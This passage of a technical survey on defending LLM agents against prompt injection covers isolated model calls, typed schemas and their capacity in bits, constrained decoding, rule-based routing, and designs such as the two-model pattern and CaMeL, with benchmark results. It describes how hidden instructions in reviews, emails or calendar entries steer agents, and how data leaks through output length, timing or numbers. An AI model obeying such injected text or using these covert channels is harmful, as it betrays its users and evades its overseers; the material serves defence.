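Labelling a site by hand took 15 to 30 rules. The researchers also had a model write the rules from a copy of the page with all text removed, so that hostile text could not influence the labels. They then counted every group of page elements that either the model or human labellers had marked as untrusted. The model missed none of these groups on Reddit, about 6% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. Automatic labels are useful but cannot support a strict guarantee, because one mislabelled region can let an attack in.

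The quarantined model can still give wrong answers even when every label is correct. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent cannot read the project names, so it asks the quarantined model about each one. If an attacker's project gets the model to answer "yes", the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project. Isolation limits how far such an attack spreads. If each product review gets a separate call, for example, an instruction in one review cannot change how the model reads the others, so an attacker would have to control many reviews to change the overall result.

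Labelling is easier for the hospital than for a web agent, because the hospital can treat all report text as untrusted and all of its own instructions as trusted.

### The dispute over shared context

Many developers have argued for the opposite approach, in which agents see as much of one another's work as possible. Yan (2025) made this case in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, written for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In Yan's example, one agent builds the background for a copy of the game *Flappy Bird* and another builds the bird. The first might produce scenery in the style of *Super Mario Bros.*, while the second makes a bird that doesn't match it. Giving both agents the original request would not solve this, because each would still make small decisions about style that the request left open. Yan therefore recommended a single agent with one continuous context, with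 a second model to condense the history for very long tasks.

The next day, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a system built on separate contexts. A lead agent splits a research question among subagents, which search in parallel and report back. On an internal test, this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. For example, it could find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent failed after a series of slow searches.

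The gain may come more from extra computation than from isolation. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a test of web browsing. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both designs equal budgets of thinking tokens on questions that require linking several facts, and single agents did as well or better. Their theory predicts that multiple agents become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly, which fits the collapse that Klang and colleagues saw in large batches.

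The two companies disagreed less than it seems from their posts. Yan was mainly concerned with coding, and Anthropic said that most coding was a poor fit for its design because parts of a program depend on one another. Anthropic's subagents also worked poorly when their instructions were vague. In one case, a subagent researched the car-chip shortage of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

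The two companies' positions have since moved closer together. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that multi-agent systems now work well for Cognition if only one agent writes and the others advise. An agent that reviews Devin's code finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. It works best when it starts without the coding agent's context. Yan suggests that a short context leaves the reviewer more attention for details, and that a reviewer that has not read the user's instructions can question the coding agent's assumptions. The post gives no figures for a reviewer with shared context, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

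Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* now advises developers to start with one agent, because multiple agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens for the same task. It recommends dividing work by the information each part needs. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, since it already has the relevant context, but separate agents can research markets in Asia and Europe. When Anthropic divided software work among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens coordinating than working.

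Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) distinguishes subagents, which end after one task, from "teammates", which persist across many tasks. Teammates can improve as they accumulate context. The hospital needs subagents, because a persistent harm agent would still have report 117 in its context when it read report 118.

Other researchers are still developing shared contexts. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), coding agents add their findings to a common record, and other agents can build on or correct them. The evidence that such sharing helps is mixed. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) tested two ways for agents to learn of one another's failed attempts and detected no benefit, but the comparison used only 8 to 17 informative pairs of runs and could easily have missed one.

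The share of tasks that suit isolation is also uncertain. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, from the research group Epoch AI, argues that multi-agent systems offer large gains only when a task splits into parts that need little shared context. Epoch AI believes most economically important tasks can be split this way but calls the exact share an open problem.

Whether to isolate calls depends mainly on whether their outputs have to fit together. The hospital's answers on harm and equipment don't have to match the way a bird and its background do. If the category call returns "near miss" and the harm call returns "yes", the conflict is useful because staff can see that at least one answer is probably wrong.

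### Shared biases and missing facts

The hospital's four calls share a model as well as a report, so they also share the model's blind spots. Suppose a nurse writes "#NOF", hospital shorthand for a broken hip, and the model doesn't recognise it. The category call and the harm call could both go wrong as a result. (A later section works through the arithmetic of such correlated errors.)

In the 2026 post, Yan plays down this problem, arguing that two agents running the same model are less alike than one person doing both jobs, because each agent's behaviour depends on its context. Any bias they share would come from training, which Yan assumes is of high quality. This is less reassuring for the hospital, because the contexts are almost identical and training might have missed an unfamiliar abbreviation.

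Isolation can also deprive a call of a fact it needs. In one IsolateGPT test, a user gave personal and medical details to an app for booking doctors' appointments, then asked a travel app to book a flight. The shared-context system passed information about the user's heart surgery to the travel app. IsolateGPT asked for permission first, and when the user refused, it withheld both the medical history and the name and email address required for the booking, so the user had to type in the name and email address again. Wu and colleagues consider this a necessary trade-off.

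The problem is worse for agents that have to act on what they read. An agent that fixes software bugs, for example, may need details from a bug report written by a stranger. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for systems split into a quarantined and a privileged agent. The quarantined agent follows the privileged agent's progress and sends it short hints about what to do next. Because the quarantined agent has access to what the privileged agent has seen, a hint only has to supply the missing information.

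The software blocks or shortens any hint over a set length and checks it with an injection detector. Hu and colleagues report that this stopped attacks while the agents could still do their work. But the defence depends on their observation that attacks on the strongest models usually need long texts, and a shorter attack that worked would get through. The hints are also a form of chaining, so the hospital could not use them.

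In the hospital, the same gap appears when a report reads only "Same problem as report 94, but this time she hit her head." The equipment call doesn't have enough information to determine whether anything failed. The office's code could add the text of report 94 to the prompt. This wouldn't be chaining, because report 94 is not an agent's output, but a hostile sentence in it could then affect the answers for every report that cites it. If few reports depend on earlier ones this way, it is probably better to have a person read them.

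## Restricting what a call may return

A call that reads a single report can still return any text, including an instruction copied from that report. Typed outputs prevent this. The builder writes a *schema* describing every permitted answer, and the software rejects anything else. For example, the harm call's schema might permit only a "harm" field with the value "yes", "no" or "unclear".

One way to enforce a schema is to check each finished output. In *Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines*, Asthana, DeLuca and Patel (2026) checked the output of every stage in two pipelines before storing it. In one pipeline, 2 of 100 outputs failed the check, and in the other, none of 40 did. The software can reject an invalid output and try again (a later section covers retries), or it can prevent the model from producing one.

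### How constrained decoding works

A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one. *Constrained decoding* removes the tokens that would break the schema before the software picks:

1. Before any call runs, the software translates the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules that defines every permitted output down to the last character.
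2. It converts the grammar into an *automaton*, a set of states that each stand for a point in a permitted output. For each state, it lists the tokens that could come next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the software needs to build this index only once per schema.
3. During the call, the software looks up the current state and *masks* every token that is not on the list, which sets its probability to zero.
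4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, picks a token and moves to the next state.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the output is complete.

If the schema lets objects sit inside other objects, the software also has to track which ones are still open. *DConstrain* (2026) describes the usual solution, a stack that adds a return point when a nested object opens and removes it when the object closes. The hospital's schemas have no nesting, so they don't need this stack. The method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) generates text almost as fast as a model without constraints, so speed is no longer much of an obstacle.

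Step 4 divides each permitted token's probability by the total probability of all permitted tokens. Suppose the harm call has written everything up to the answer, and the model gives 50% to "yes", 20% to "no", 10% to "unclear" and 20% to tokens outside the schema. The permitted tokens total 80%, so dividing by 0.8 raises their probabilities to 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva et al., 2026) uses this to prove that the mask cannot make the true answer less likely. Masking divides the probability of the true answer by the Z of every step that leads to it, and no Z is greater than one. The proof compares outputs with the same prompt and preceding reasoning, and it assumes that the schema permits the true answer. For example, if a report doesn't reveal whether anyone was hurt and the schema permits only "yes" and "no", the assumption fails and every possible output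 is false.

The mask also checks only one token ahead. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this limitation myopic. Suppose the category list includes "fall" but not "fracture", and the model starts to spell out "fracture" with the token "f". The mask allows "f" because "fall" also begins with it, and then permits only "all", so the office would record a fracture as a fall. Labels that start with different tokens avoid this.

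The mask also doesn't ensure that the output finishes, since a call can hit its length limit halfway through. Lee and colleagues found that constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. So the software should still check the finished output.

### Valid form and true content

The proof by Nguyen and colleagues counts a malformed output and a false one as equally wrong, but the two are very different for the hospital. The software can detect a malformed answer and give the report to a person, but it can't tell a false "no" on patient harm from a true one. A mask that turns malformed answers into false ones could therefore leave the office worse off even if it slightly raised accuracy.

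Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured this shift in three language models small enough to run on a personal device. On a set of short puzzles, enforcing a schema instead of only asking for the format in the prompt raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%. But correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. One model got more answers right with the schema because it had followed the format so badly without it.

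In a second test, a model had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid with and without the mask, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. Almost all the additional errors were in the duration field. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting produced an entry with the right person, date, time and topic but a duration of 180 minutes. A calendar would accept this entry, and a retry triggered only by invalid outputs would not run.

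This result is hard to reconcile with the proof, because if every output was valid without the mask, the mask should have had little to remove. One possible explanation is that a mask can require specific spacing or field order, and so exclude text that a later check would have accepted. A builder who looked only at the share of valid outputs would have missed the problem, so the hospital should compare a sample of answers with those of staff.

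### Whether format restrictions make answers worse

The debate began when *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that models reasoned less well when they had to put their reasoning and answer into a structured format such as JSON. Researchers later disagreed about whether the mask or the instruction to use the format caused the decline.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of the format instruction from that of the mask. They tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, using JSON and three other formats. All six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did worse on average at reasoning when they had to use a format. The instruction alone lowered their scores by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points, and the instruction and mask together lowered them by 2.3 to 8.7. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it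 without the mask.

The instruction barely lowered the scores of three of the four commercial models. But one of these, GPT-5.4-nano, failed badly when a mask enforced a format other than JSON. Its mathematics score fell by 59 points with XML, partly because it filled the answer field with statements that it was about to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that its developer trained it on structured output only in JSON, which is a reason to prefer JSON when there is a choice.

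Nguyen and colleagues also found that the prompt matters more than the mask. With the prompt and format held constant, constrained decoding generally matched or beat free generation on the open-weight models they tested. Most of the improvement, up to 17.4%, came from masks that used knowledge about the answer. For example, when the task was to join the last letters of four names, the mask permitted only four-letter answers. The hospital's list of categories is the same type of constraint.

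*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that how much accuracy a model loses when it must answer in JSON depends on how close it is to the limit of its ability. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. A prompt that requested the same content in ordinary prose lowered Haiku's score only to 80.7%, so the longer instructions explain only a small part of the loss. Even the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on competition problems, though that was only 7 answers out of 133.

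Lee and colleagues tested the same Haiku model and found no loss. The schemas probably explain the difference from Fan's result. Fan's schema required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe an approach and verify each step, and many of Haiku's answers were cut off at the token limit. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

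The studies agree more about the remedy, which is to let the model reason before it fills in the typed field. In Fan's study, Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o-mini about 87% when they solved each problem in free text and then converted the solution to JSON. When GPT-4o-mini had to answer through a function call, which in practice left no room for visible reasoning, it scored 10% instead of 60%. Lee and colleagues found that a second formatting pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Hidden reasoning before the answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11.

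The hospital's questions are much easier than competition mathematics, and its schemas ask for a single word, so the format itself should do little harm. The greater danger is that a one-word schema leaves no room to reason about a confusing report. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) addresses this by letting the model write freely until it produces a trigger token and applying the mask only from that point. Nguyen and colleagues report that this adds fewer than 15 tokens to an output. The software then saves the typed field and discards the reasoning, as in the web-masking system described earlier.

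Using a second call to format the first call's answer needs more care, because the second call reads free text that the first one wrote. The hospital could allow this only if it treated the two calls as one agent. Both would have to handle the same question about the same report, and only the typed answer could leave the pair.

### How much a schema can carry

The number of different outputs a schema permits limits how much an attacker can send through it. If field i can take nᵢ values, the capacity of the schema in bits is

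C = log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + … + log₂ nₖ

where one bit is a choice between two possibilities. The hospital's four answers have 12 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations, so each report carries at most log₂ 12 + 3, or about 6.6 bits. For 200 reports this comes to 1,317 bits a day.

Text can carry far more information. An English keyboard has 95 printable characters, so each character can carry log₂ 95, or about 6.6 bits, and a 200-character comment can carry about 1,300 bits. One comment on a single report could therefore hold as much information as all 800 of the day's answers.

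The capacity is an upper limit on what passes through, not an estimate of harm. A visitor whose report fully controlled all four calls could choose only among 96 combinations of answers. No call in the hospital reads those answers, so the limit matters mainly if something goes wrong elsewhere, such as a nurse pasting an answer into a new report or an engineer later connecting the table to another agent. Because the answers are typed, neither mistake would let an injected sentence through.

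Some types look restrictive but don't limit how much information a call can return. An integer with no maximum can have any number of digits, and if each pair of digits stands for a character, a 400-digit number can spell out any 200-character message. An array of yes/no values carries one bit per item, so 1,300 items hold about as much as that message. A model is unlikely to decode such a number and obey it, but setting a maximum means the builder doesn't have to rely on that. For example, a whole-number score from 0 to 10 carries at most 3.5 bits.

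Arrays also carry information in their length and order. Suppose the category call could return up to three of the 12 categories. It would have 1,885 possible outputs, or about 10.9 bits, counting the empty list and treating different orders and repeats as distinct. If the software removes repeats and sorts the list alphabetically, only 299 remain, or about 8.2 bits. Sorting also helps because staff might otherwise read the first category as the most important.

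The way the model writes its answer can also carry extra information, for example through added spaces or a number written as "1.00" instead of "1". If a field is optional, leaving it out is one more value. The software can remove these variations by converting each answer into its own fixed codes and storing only the codes.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to secrets. L3M is Amazon's software for running agents. In one example, an agent that can read private source code but has no internet access sends questions to a second agent, which can search the web but cannot see the code. If the software pads the first agent's entire correspondence to a fixed size of k bytes, at most 8k bits about the code can get out, however much the second agent sends. Without the padding, the length of a message would also reveal information. The limit also fails if the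 agents can signal through the timing or number of their messages, and L3M does not yet enforce a budget for such leaks.

### Type-directed privilege separation

Unlike the hospital, an assistant that must act on what it reads has to let some answers reach the agent with the tools. FIDES lets true/false answers through for this reason, but its developers did not test restricted types. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026) built and tested a design around such types in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*.

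As in Willison's pattern, a quarantined agent reads the untrusted text and a privileged agent acts. The quarantined agent may return only four types of value:

- integers
- floating-point numbers, such as 3.7
- true/false values
- choices from a list that the designer has vetted.

It can combine these into objects and short arrays. Arrays must be short because a long one could encode a message. Free text can pass only as an opaque reference. Information can flow freely to the quarantined agent, since that agent has no power to misuse it.

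Jacob and colleagues compared this design with an undefended agent on three tasks:

| Task | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent had to find and buy a product that matched a request, and the attacker hid an instruction in a customer review to steer it away from the right one. In the typed version, the quarantined agent turned each review into two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent saw the median of each and the number of reviews. This did not reduce completed purchases, but the agent probably had little need for the reviews,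 because the researchers had added artificial ones to an existing benchmark that scores an agent on whether the product fits the request.

The scheduling agent negotiated a time by email while it had access to the user's private calendar, and the attacker asked it to reveal the calendar's contents. The typed version reduced each email thread to a list of one-hour slots. Types suit this task because a slot holds nearly everything that matters for it. The typed version added the meeting's description to the calendar through an opaque reference.

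Bug fixing was much harder. The agent received a real bug report from a public code repository, and the attacker added an instruction to create an unrelated file. In the typed version, the work went through several steps:

1. The quarantined agent read the report and explored the code. It returned a bug type from a list of about 50, the expected size of the fix, and a list of suspicious regions, each with a file number, a role and the first and last line.
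2. A planner, which never saw the report, used this to write three possible plans.
3. A quarantined judge read the report, compared the plans in pairs and returned only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged agent received the typed description and the chosen plan, and wrote the fix.

Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop from 68.3% to 45.0% to the importance of ordinary language in bug reports. Line numbers can show where a fault might be, but not what the reporter expected to happen. A user might report that a function should keep the time zone when it converts a date. The planner would have only the function's location and the fact that the bug involved a conversion, so it would have to guess that the time zone should be kept.

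The types were not especially narrow, either. In a repository of 4,096 files with up to 1,024 lines each, one region with one of eight roles can carry 12 + 3 + 10 + 10 = 35 bits. Ten regions could carry 350 bits, as much as about 53 characters of text. But the types could not express the right facts. This limit also protects the privileged agent better than the capacity alone would suggest, because a list of line numbers does not read as an instruction.

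The hints proposed by Hu and colleagues, discussed earlier, instead allow up to 100 characters of free text each. Their agent fixed 62.5% of bugs on a similar set of tasks, compared with 61.2% for an undefended agent. But an attack designed around the defence succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). None of those 11 succeeded again when the researchers reran them five times each, so luck played a large part. Longer hints improved the agent's work but also gave attackers more room, so a builder who needs free text gives up the guarantee.

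As with web masking, the zeros in the table follow mostly from the design. The experiments used one fixed injection per task and counted only attacks in which the agent carried out the injected instruction. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading information from their definition of an attack but acknowledge that it could still do harm.

### A reader with three possible answers

L3M includes a much narrower design for an agent that sorts bug reports and can change code. When the agent needs to know about a web page, it calls a small program instead of reading the page. The program fetches the page, gives it to a fresh subagent that has no access to the network or the project's files, and asks the subagent one question, such as whether the page reports a new fault in a particular component. The program converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear" and passes only that word to the agent. If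 the subagent gives any other reply, crashes or takes too long, the program returns "unclear".

Even if a hostile page takes complete control of the subagent, it can influence the acting agent by at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per call. Eisenach and colleagues state that this limit holds only if the timing and failures of a call reveal nothing beyond the returned word. If the acting agent can see how long each call took, a page could send extra information by making the subagent answer quickly or slowly. A distinct error message for each type of crash would also leak information. Returning "unclear" for every failure prevents the leak through error messages, and releasing each answer after a fixed delay would help to prevent the leak through timing.

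The limit applies to each call separately, so an agent that asks 100 questions about a page could receive up to 158 bits. A builder therefore needs to cap the number of questions too. The protection also disappears if the agent can fetch the page itself.

The hospital could copy the rule for failures, but staff would then see "unclear" both when a report is ambiguous and when the software has broken down. If the harm check failed on every report one morning, they might blame the reports. The software can record the real reason in a log that engineers read and no call can access.

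### What types cannot stop

A visitor who wants to hide an injury only needs to change one answer from "yes" to "no", and a schema that carries a single bit allows that. Eisenach and colleagues concede that limiting how far a page can steer their reader's answer doesn't make the answer right. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent could receive a correctly typed list of the wrong files, and dishonest reviews could lower a product's score without containing any instruction.

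Restricting a call to fewer bits does help against false answers that depend on detail. An attacker can't use the harm field to invent a witness or name a different nurse. But the types don't prevent a false answer to the hospital's most important question, so the office has to rely on the model's accuracy and on people reading the reports.

Types also can't stop a model from deciding what matters most. Suppose the office replaced the harm question with a severity score from 0 to 10. Each score would carry only 3.5 bits and could not contain an instruction. But staff would soon read the highest-scoring reports first, so the model would determine which 80 reports went unread.

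Returning the index of a "best" option has the same effect. In Jacob and colleagues' design, the judge returns a number from one to three, which limits an attacker to choosing among plans that other agents wrote. This improves security, but the model still makes the decision. If a call in the hospital could return the index of the day's most serious report, software could remove that report and repeat the call, and after 120 rounds the model would have chosen the whole day's reading.

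Rankings can be less obvious than this. A category named "serious incident" ranks reports even though it is only one of 12 labels. Asthana and colleagues suggest adding a confidence field and sending low-confidence outputs to a person. Hospital staff could also sort by the confidence number, which would reflect the model more than the patient. A schema checker can't detect these problems because they depend on what the labels mean to readers.

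### Choosing a schema

The following procedure puts these points together for a single call:

1. Write down the question and every true answer it could have. Include "unclear", and add "other" if the list of categories might be incomplete. Otherwise the mask will force a false answer on some reports.
2. Have staff answer the question for a sample of old reports using only those values. If they keep wanting to add an explanation, the question may not suit a typed answer. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing before they settled on their schema for bugs.
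3. Remove scores, ranks, confidence levels and "best" choices, and reword any label that implies importance. "Unclear" can flag a doubtful report without creating a scale to sort by.
4. Give every number a minimum and maximum and every array a maximum length. Make every field compulsory, and have the software sort any array whose order has no meaning.
5. Add up the capacity. If one field accounts for most of it, check whether the office really needs that field.
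6. Let the model reason before the typed field, then discard the reasoning.
7. Check the finished output in code, and convert failures to "unclear".
8. Compare the answers with those of staff on a fresh sample. Count false answers separately from invalid ones, and count how often the call returns "unclear".

For the hospital, steps 1 and 5 might give this result:

| Field | Permitted values | Capacity |
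|---|---|---|
| Category | 12 categories or "other/unclear" | 3.70 bits |
| Patient harmed | Yes, no, unclear | 1.58 bits |
| Equipment failed | Yes, no, unclear | 1.58 bits |
| Staff member named | Yes, no, unclear | 1.58 bits |

The total is about 8.5 bits a report, or 1,691 bits a day. The extra values add 374 bits a day to the original design, which seems acceptable if the model no longer has to guess. They would not be worth adding if the model used "unclear" to avoid every difficult report, so step 8 counts how often the extra values appear.

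Some details will not fit into any list, and they belong in free text that only people read. The hospital already has such text, because the screen shows the original report beside the four answers. Another office that also wants each call to explain its answer could store the explanation in a separate column that no call can read, and display it as plain text without working links. An explanation can still mislead its reader, particularly if a hostile report shaped it, so the screen should mark it as written by a model and keep the original in view.

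## Routing by fixed rules instead of a model's judgement

After the four calls on a report have returned their typed answers, the orchestrator has to send the report to somebody. In the hospital, it can do this with a short program that never reads the report. The program looks up the answers in a table the office has written and follows the matching rows.

### A routing table for the hospital

Staff see every failed answer as "unclear", but the router needs to know how an answer failed. The software therefore also gives each answer a status: valid, invalid (outside the schema) or missing (nothing returned after ten minutes). The office's table might look like this:

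| What the router finds | What it does with the report |
|---|---|
| Patient harmed is "yes" | Adds it to the patient safety nurse's list |
| Equipment failed is "yes" | Adds it to the equipment team's list |
| Staff member named is "yes" | Adds it to the personnel manager's list |
| Any valid answer is "unclear" | Adds it to the general list, marked "unclear" |
| Any answer is invalid | Adds it to the general list, marked "check failed", and alerts an engineer |
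| Any answer is missing | Adds it to the general list, marked "check unfinished", and alerts an engineer |
| Category is "near miss" but patient harmed is "yes" | Adds it to the general list, marked "answers conflict" |
| Category is "equipment fault" but equipment failed is "no" | Adds it to the general list, marked "answers conflict" |
| No other row applies | Adds it to the general list without a mark |

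Every matching row applies, so a report of a patient hurt by a broken hoist goes on two lists. The two conflict rows each compare a pair of answers, but they only add a mark, and the screen still shows both answers. A verdict such as "urgent" would have merged the four answers into one. No row starts another call, so an answer can't affect which checks run. The next section covers the separate rule for ordering reports within each list.

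Programmers can easily mishandle missing values. If the code checks only whether the harm answer is "yes" and treats everything else as "no", a crashed harm check looks the same as a report in which nobody was hurt.

The table is small enough to check completely. Counting "invalid" and "missing" as values, the category can take 15 values and each of the other three answers can take 5, which makes 15 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,875 combinations. A test program can quickly try them all and confirm that each one puts the report on at least one list.

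### Code or a model in charge

A model could also do the routing by reading the typed answers, and perhaps the report, and then choosing who should get the report or which agent should run next. The most important difference is that a model that reads a visitor's report may follow an instruction hidden in it, while code that compares a field with the word "yes" cannot. A model that saw only the typed answers would be much safer, but a table of rules could usually replace it.

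Fixed rules also produce the same lists from the same answers every time, so an engineer can replay a wrong decision and write a test for it. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that when a model makes the control decisions, errors accumulate as a run gets longer. For example, if a model routes each report correctly 99% of the time, the chance of a day with no mistakes in 200 reports is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. This assumes that errors are independent and uncorrected, but a capable model may detect some of its own mistakes.

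Bernstein's *ADR-006* (2026), a design record for a system that coordinates coding agents, gives one practitioner's reasons for keeping models out of scheduling. In an earlier project, a model acting as manager regularly stopped giving the other agents work, which left them all idle, and better prompts did not fix this. With 12 agents and a long backlog, its context also became enormous and expensive. Bernstein's scheduler is ordinary code that uses no tokens for coordination, and its module never imports the code for calling a model.

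The record also lists drawbacks. The scheduler can't interpret an ambiguous task or revise a plan that turns out to be wrong, so people have to define tasks clearly in advance. Bernstein still offers the option of using models to split a goal into tasks and review finished work. It also lets agents add tasks to the queue, which would create a feedback path in the hospital. The record describes one team's experience and includes no measurements.

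*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) describes a controlled comparison in which three models translated programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. In one version the steps were fixed, and in the other the model chose its own tools, their order and when to retry. In both versions, the translated programs gave the right output in about 96% to 97% of test cases. The fixed version did better in its worst runs, by at most one percentage point, but the model-controlled version more often produced a program that passed every test, by 1.6 to 3.4 points. The clearest advantage of the fixed steps was that they cut token use by a factor of up to 3.5.

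A model's main advantage over fixed rules is that it can adapt to cases nobody planned for. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a Microsoft system for cloud networks that tries to combine this adaptability with fixed rules. Agents investigate new kinds of fault, and the system gradually turns solutions that keep working into fixed rules. By default, it removes the last model calls from a workflow only after at least 50 successful runs, 99% consistency in the model's classifications and a human review of the rule. Over eight months, workflows with no model calls grew from none to about 45% of runs, and the agent cost per incident fell by more than 70%. About a quarter of runs still relied on agents to direct the work. These figures come from one company and have no control group, but they suggest that fixed rules can cover much of a repetitive workload.

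### Fixing decisions before reading the data

Many assistants need more freedom than the hospital's router but can still make some decisions before they read any untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several designs for such assistants.

In the *action selector*, a model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer service bot might retrieve a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the page for changing a password. Hostile text in the order records can't affect the bot, because it doesn't read those records. The customer's own message could still make it choose the wrong action, but only from the list. But the bot also can't answer questions about what the order contains.

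*Plan-then-execute* lets the model see results but not change its list of actions in response. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The model first commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss's address, and then carries them out. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change the text of the email, because the model writes the email after reading the calendar.

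Willison's *two-model pattern* keeps that text away from the planner altogether by splitting the work between a privileged and a quarantined model. For example, the privileged model can output an instruction to email "VAR1" without receiving the address that the quarantined model extracted from a document. The controller substitutes the address when it runs the email tool.

The controller should also choose the label itself. In a post on the designs of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Willison doubted that limiting names taken from untrusted text to 30 characters would make them safe, because a short name can still read like a command.

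Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, built a system with similar labels and added checks on how untrusted data affects privileged actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, their agent completed 56% of tasks while resisting attack, compared with 28% for an ordinary agent. They point out that some users ask for what these designs try to prevent. If a user tells an agent to find an installation guide online and follow it, whoever wrote the guide determines what the agent does next, even if the guide contains no hidden instruction.

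In the two-model pattern, an injected instruction can also corrupt a value used in a correct plan, even when the request is ordinary. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model plans the right steps without reading the notes. But an instruction in the notes could make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, and the controller would then send the document there.

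### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, addresses this weakness. It is an example of *code-then-execute*, in which the model's plan is a computer program. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

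1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and records that the contents are untrusted.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address. Its output must have the form of an email address.
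4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address is untrusted too.
5. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks a policy. If the recipient is someone the user already trusts, the email goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

The records attached to each value are called *capabilities*. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), they list where the value came from and who may read it, and each policy is a Python function that the interpreter runs just before it calls a tool. An attacker who controls the email can change the address, but the false address still has the record of where it came from.

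The design may also help with privacy. The company that runs the privileged model sees only the user's request, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer.

#### Results on AgentDojo

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system. No attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task.

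Later tests found a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes an adapted version of CaMeL that blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. The policies seem to be the main reason for such losses. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL completed 13 to 17 of 21 messaging tasks with its policies off, depending on the model, and only 4 to 6 with them on. Garby and colleagues found a similar drop on banking tasks, from about 69% to 37.5%.

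In the banking tests, the policies prevented few additional attacks. Five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the policies off, and none of 588 with them on. The plan alone defeats many of these attacks, because in about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs the attacker needed a tool or file that a sensible plan for the task would never use. If a user only wants a summary of recent payments, for example, the program contains no step that sends money.

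But a plan gives little protection if it allows every action. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. With the policies off, the privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool the instructions called for, so the attacker could still choose the action. The installation guide has the same problem, and a policy can solve it only by blocking part of what the user asked for.

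The benchmark may also make the policies look less useful than they are, because its attacks were not designed to defeat CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues note that twelve defences that rely on models or filters looked strong on fixed sets of attacks, but most later failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them. They tested Progent, a defence that checks actions in code, against an adaptive attack, and it held up. The test was small, used one weak model and one style of attack, and didn't include CaMeL.

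#### Limits outside the benchmark

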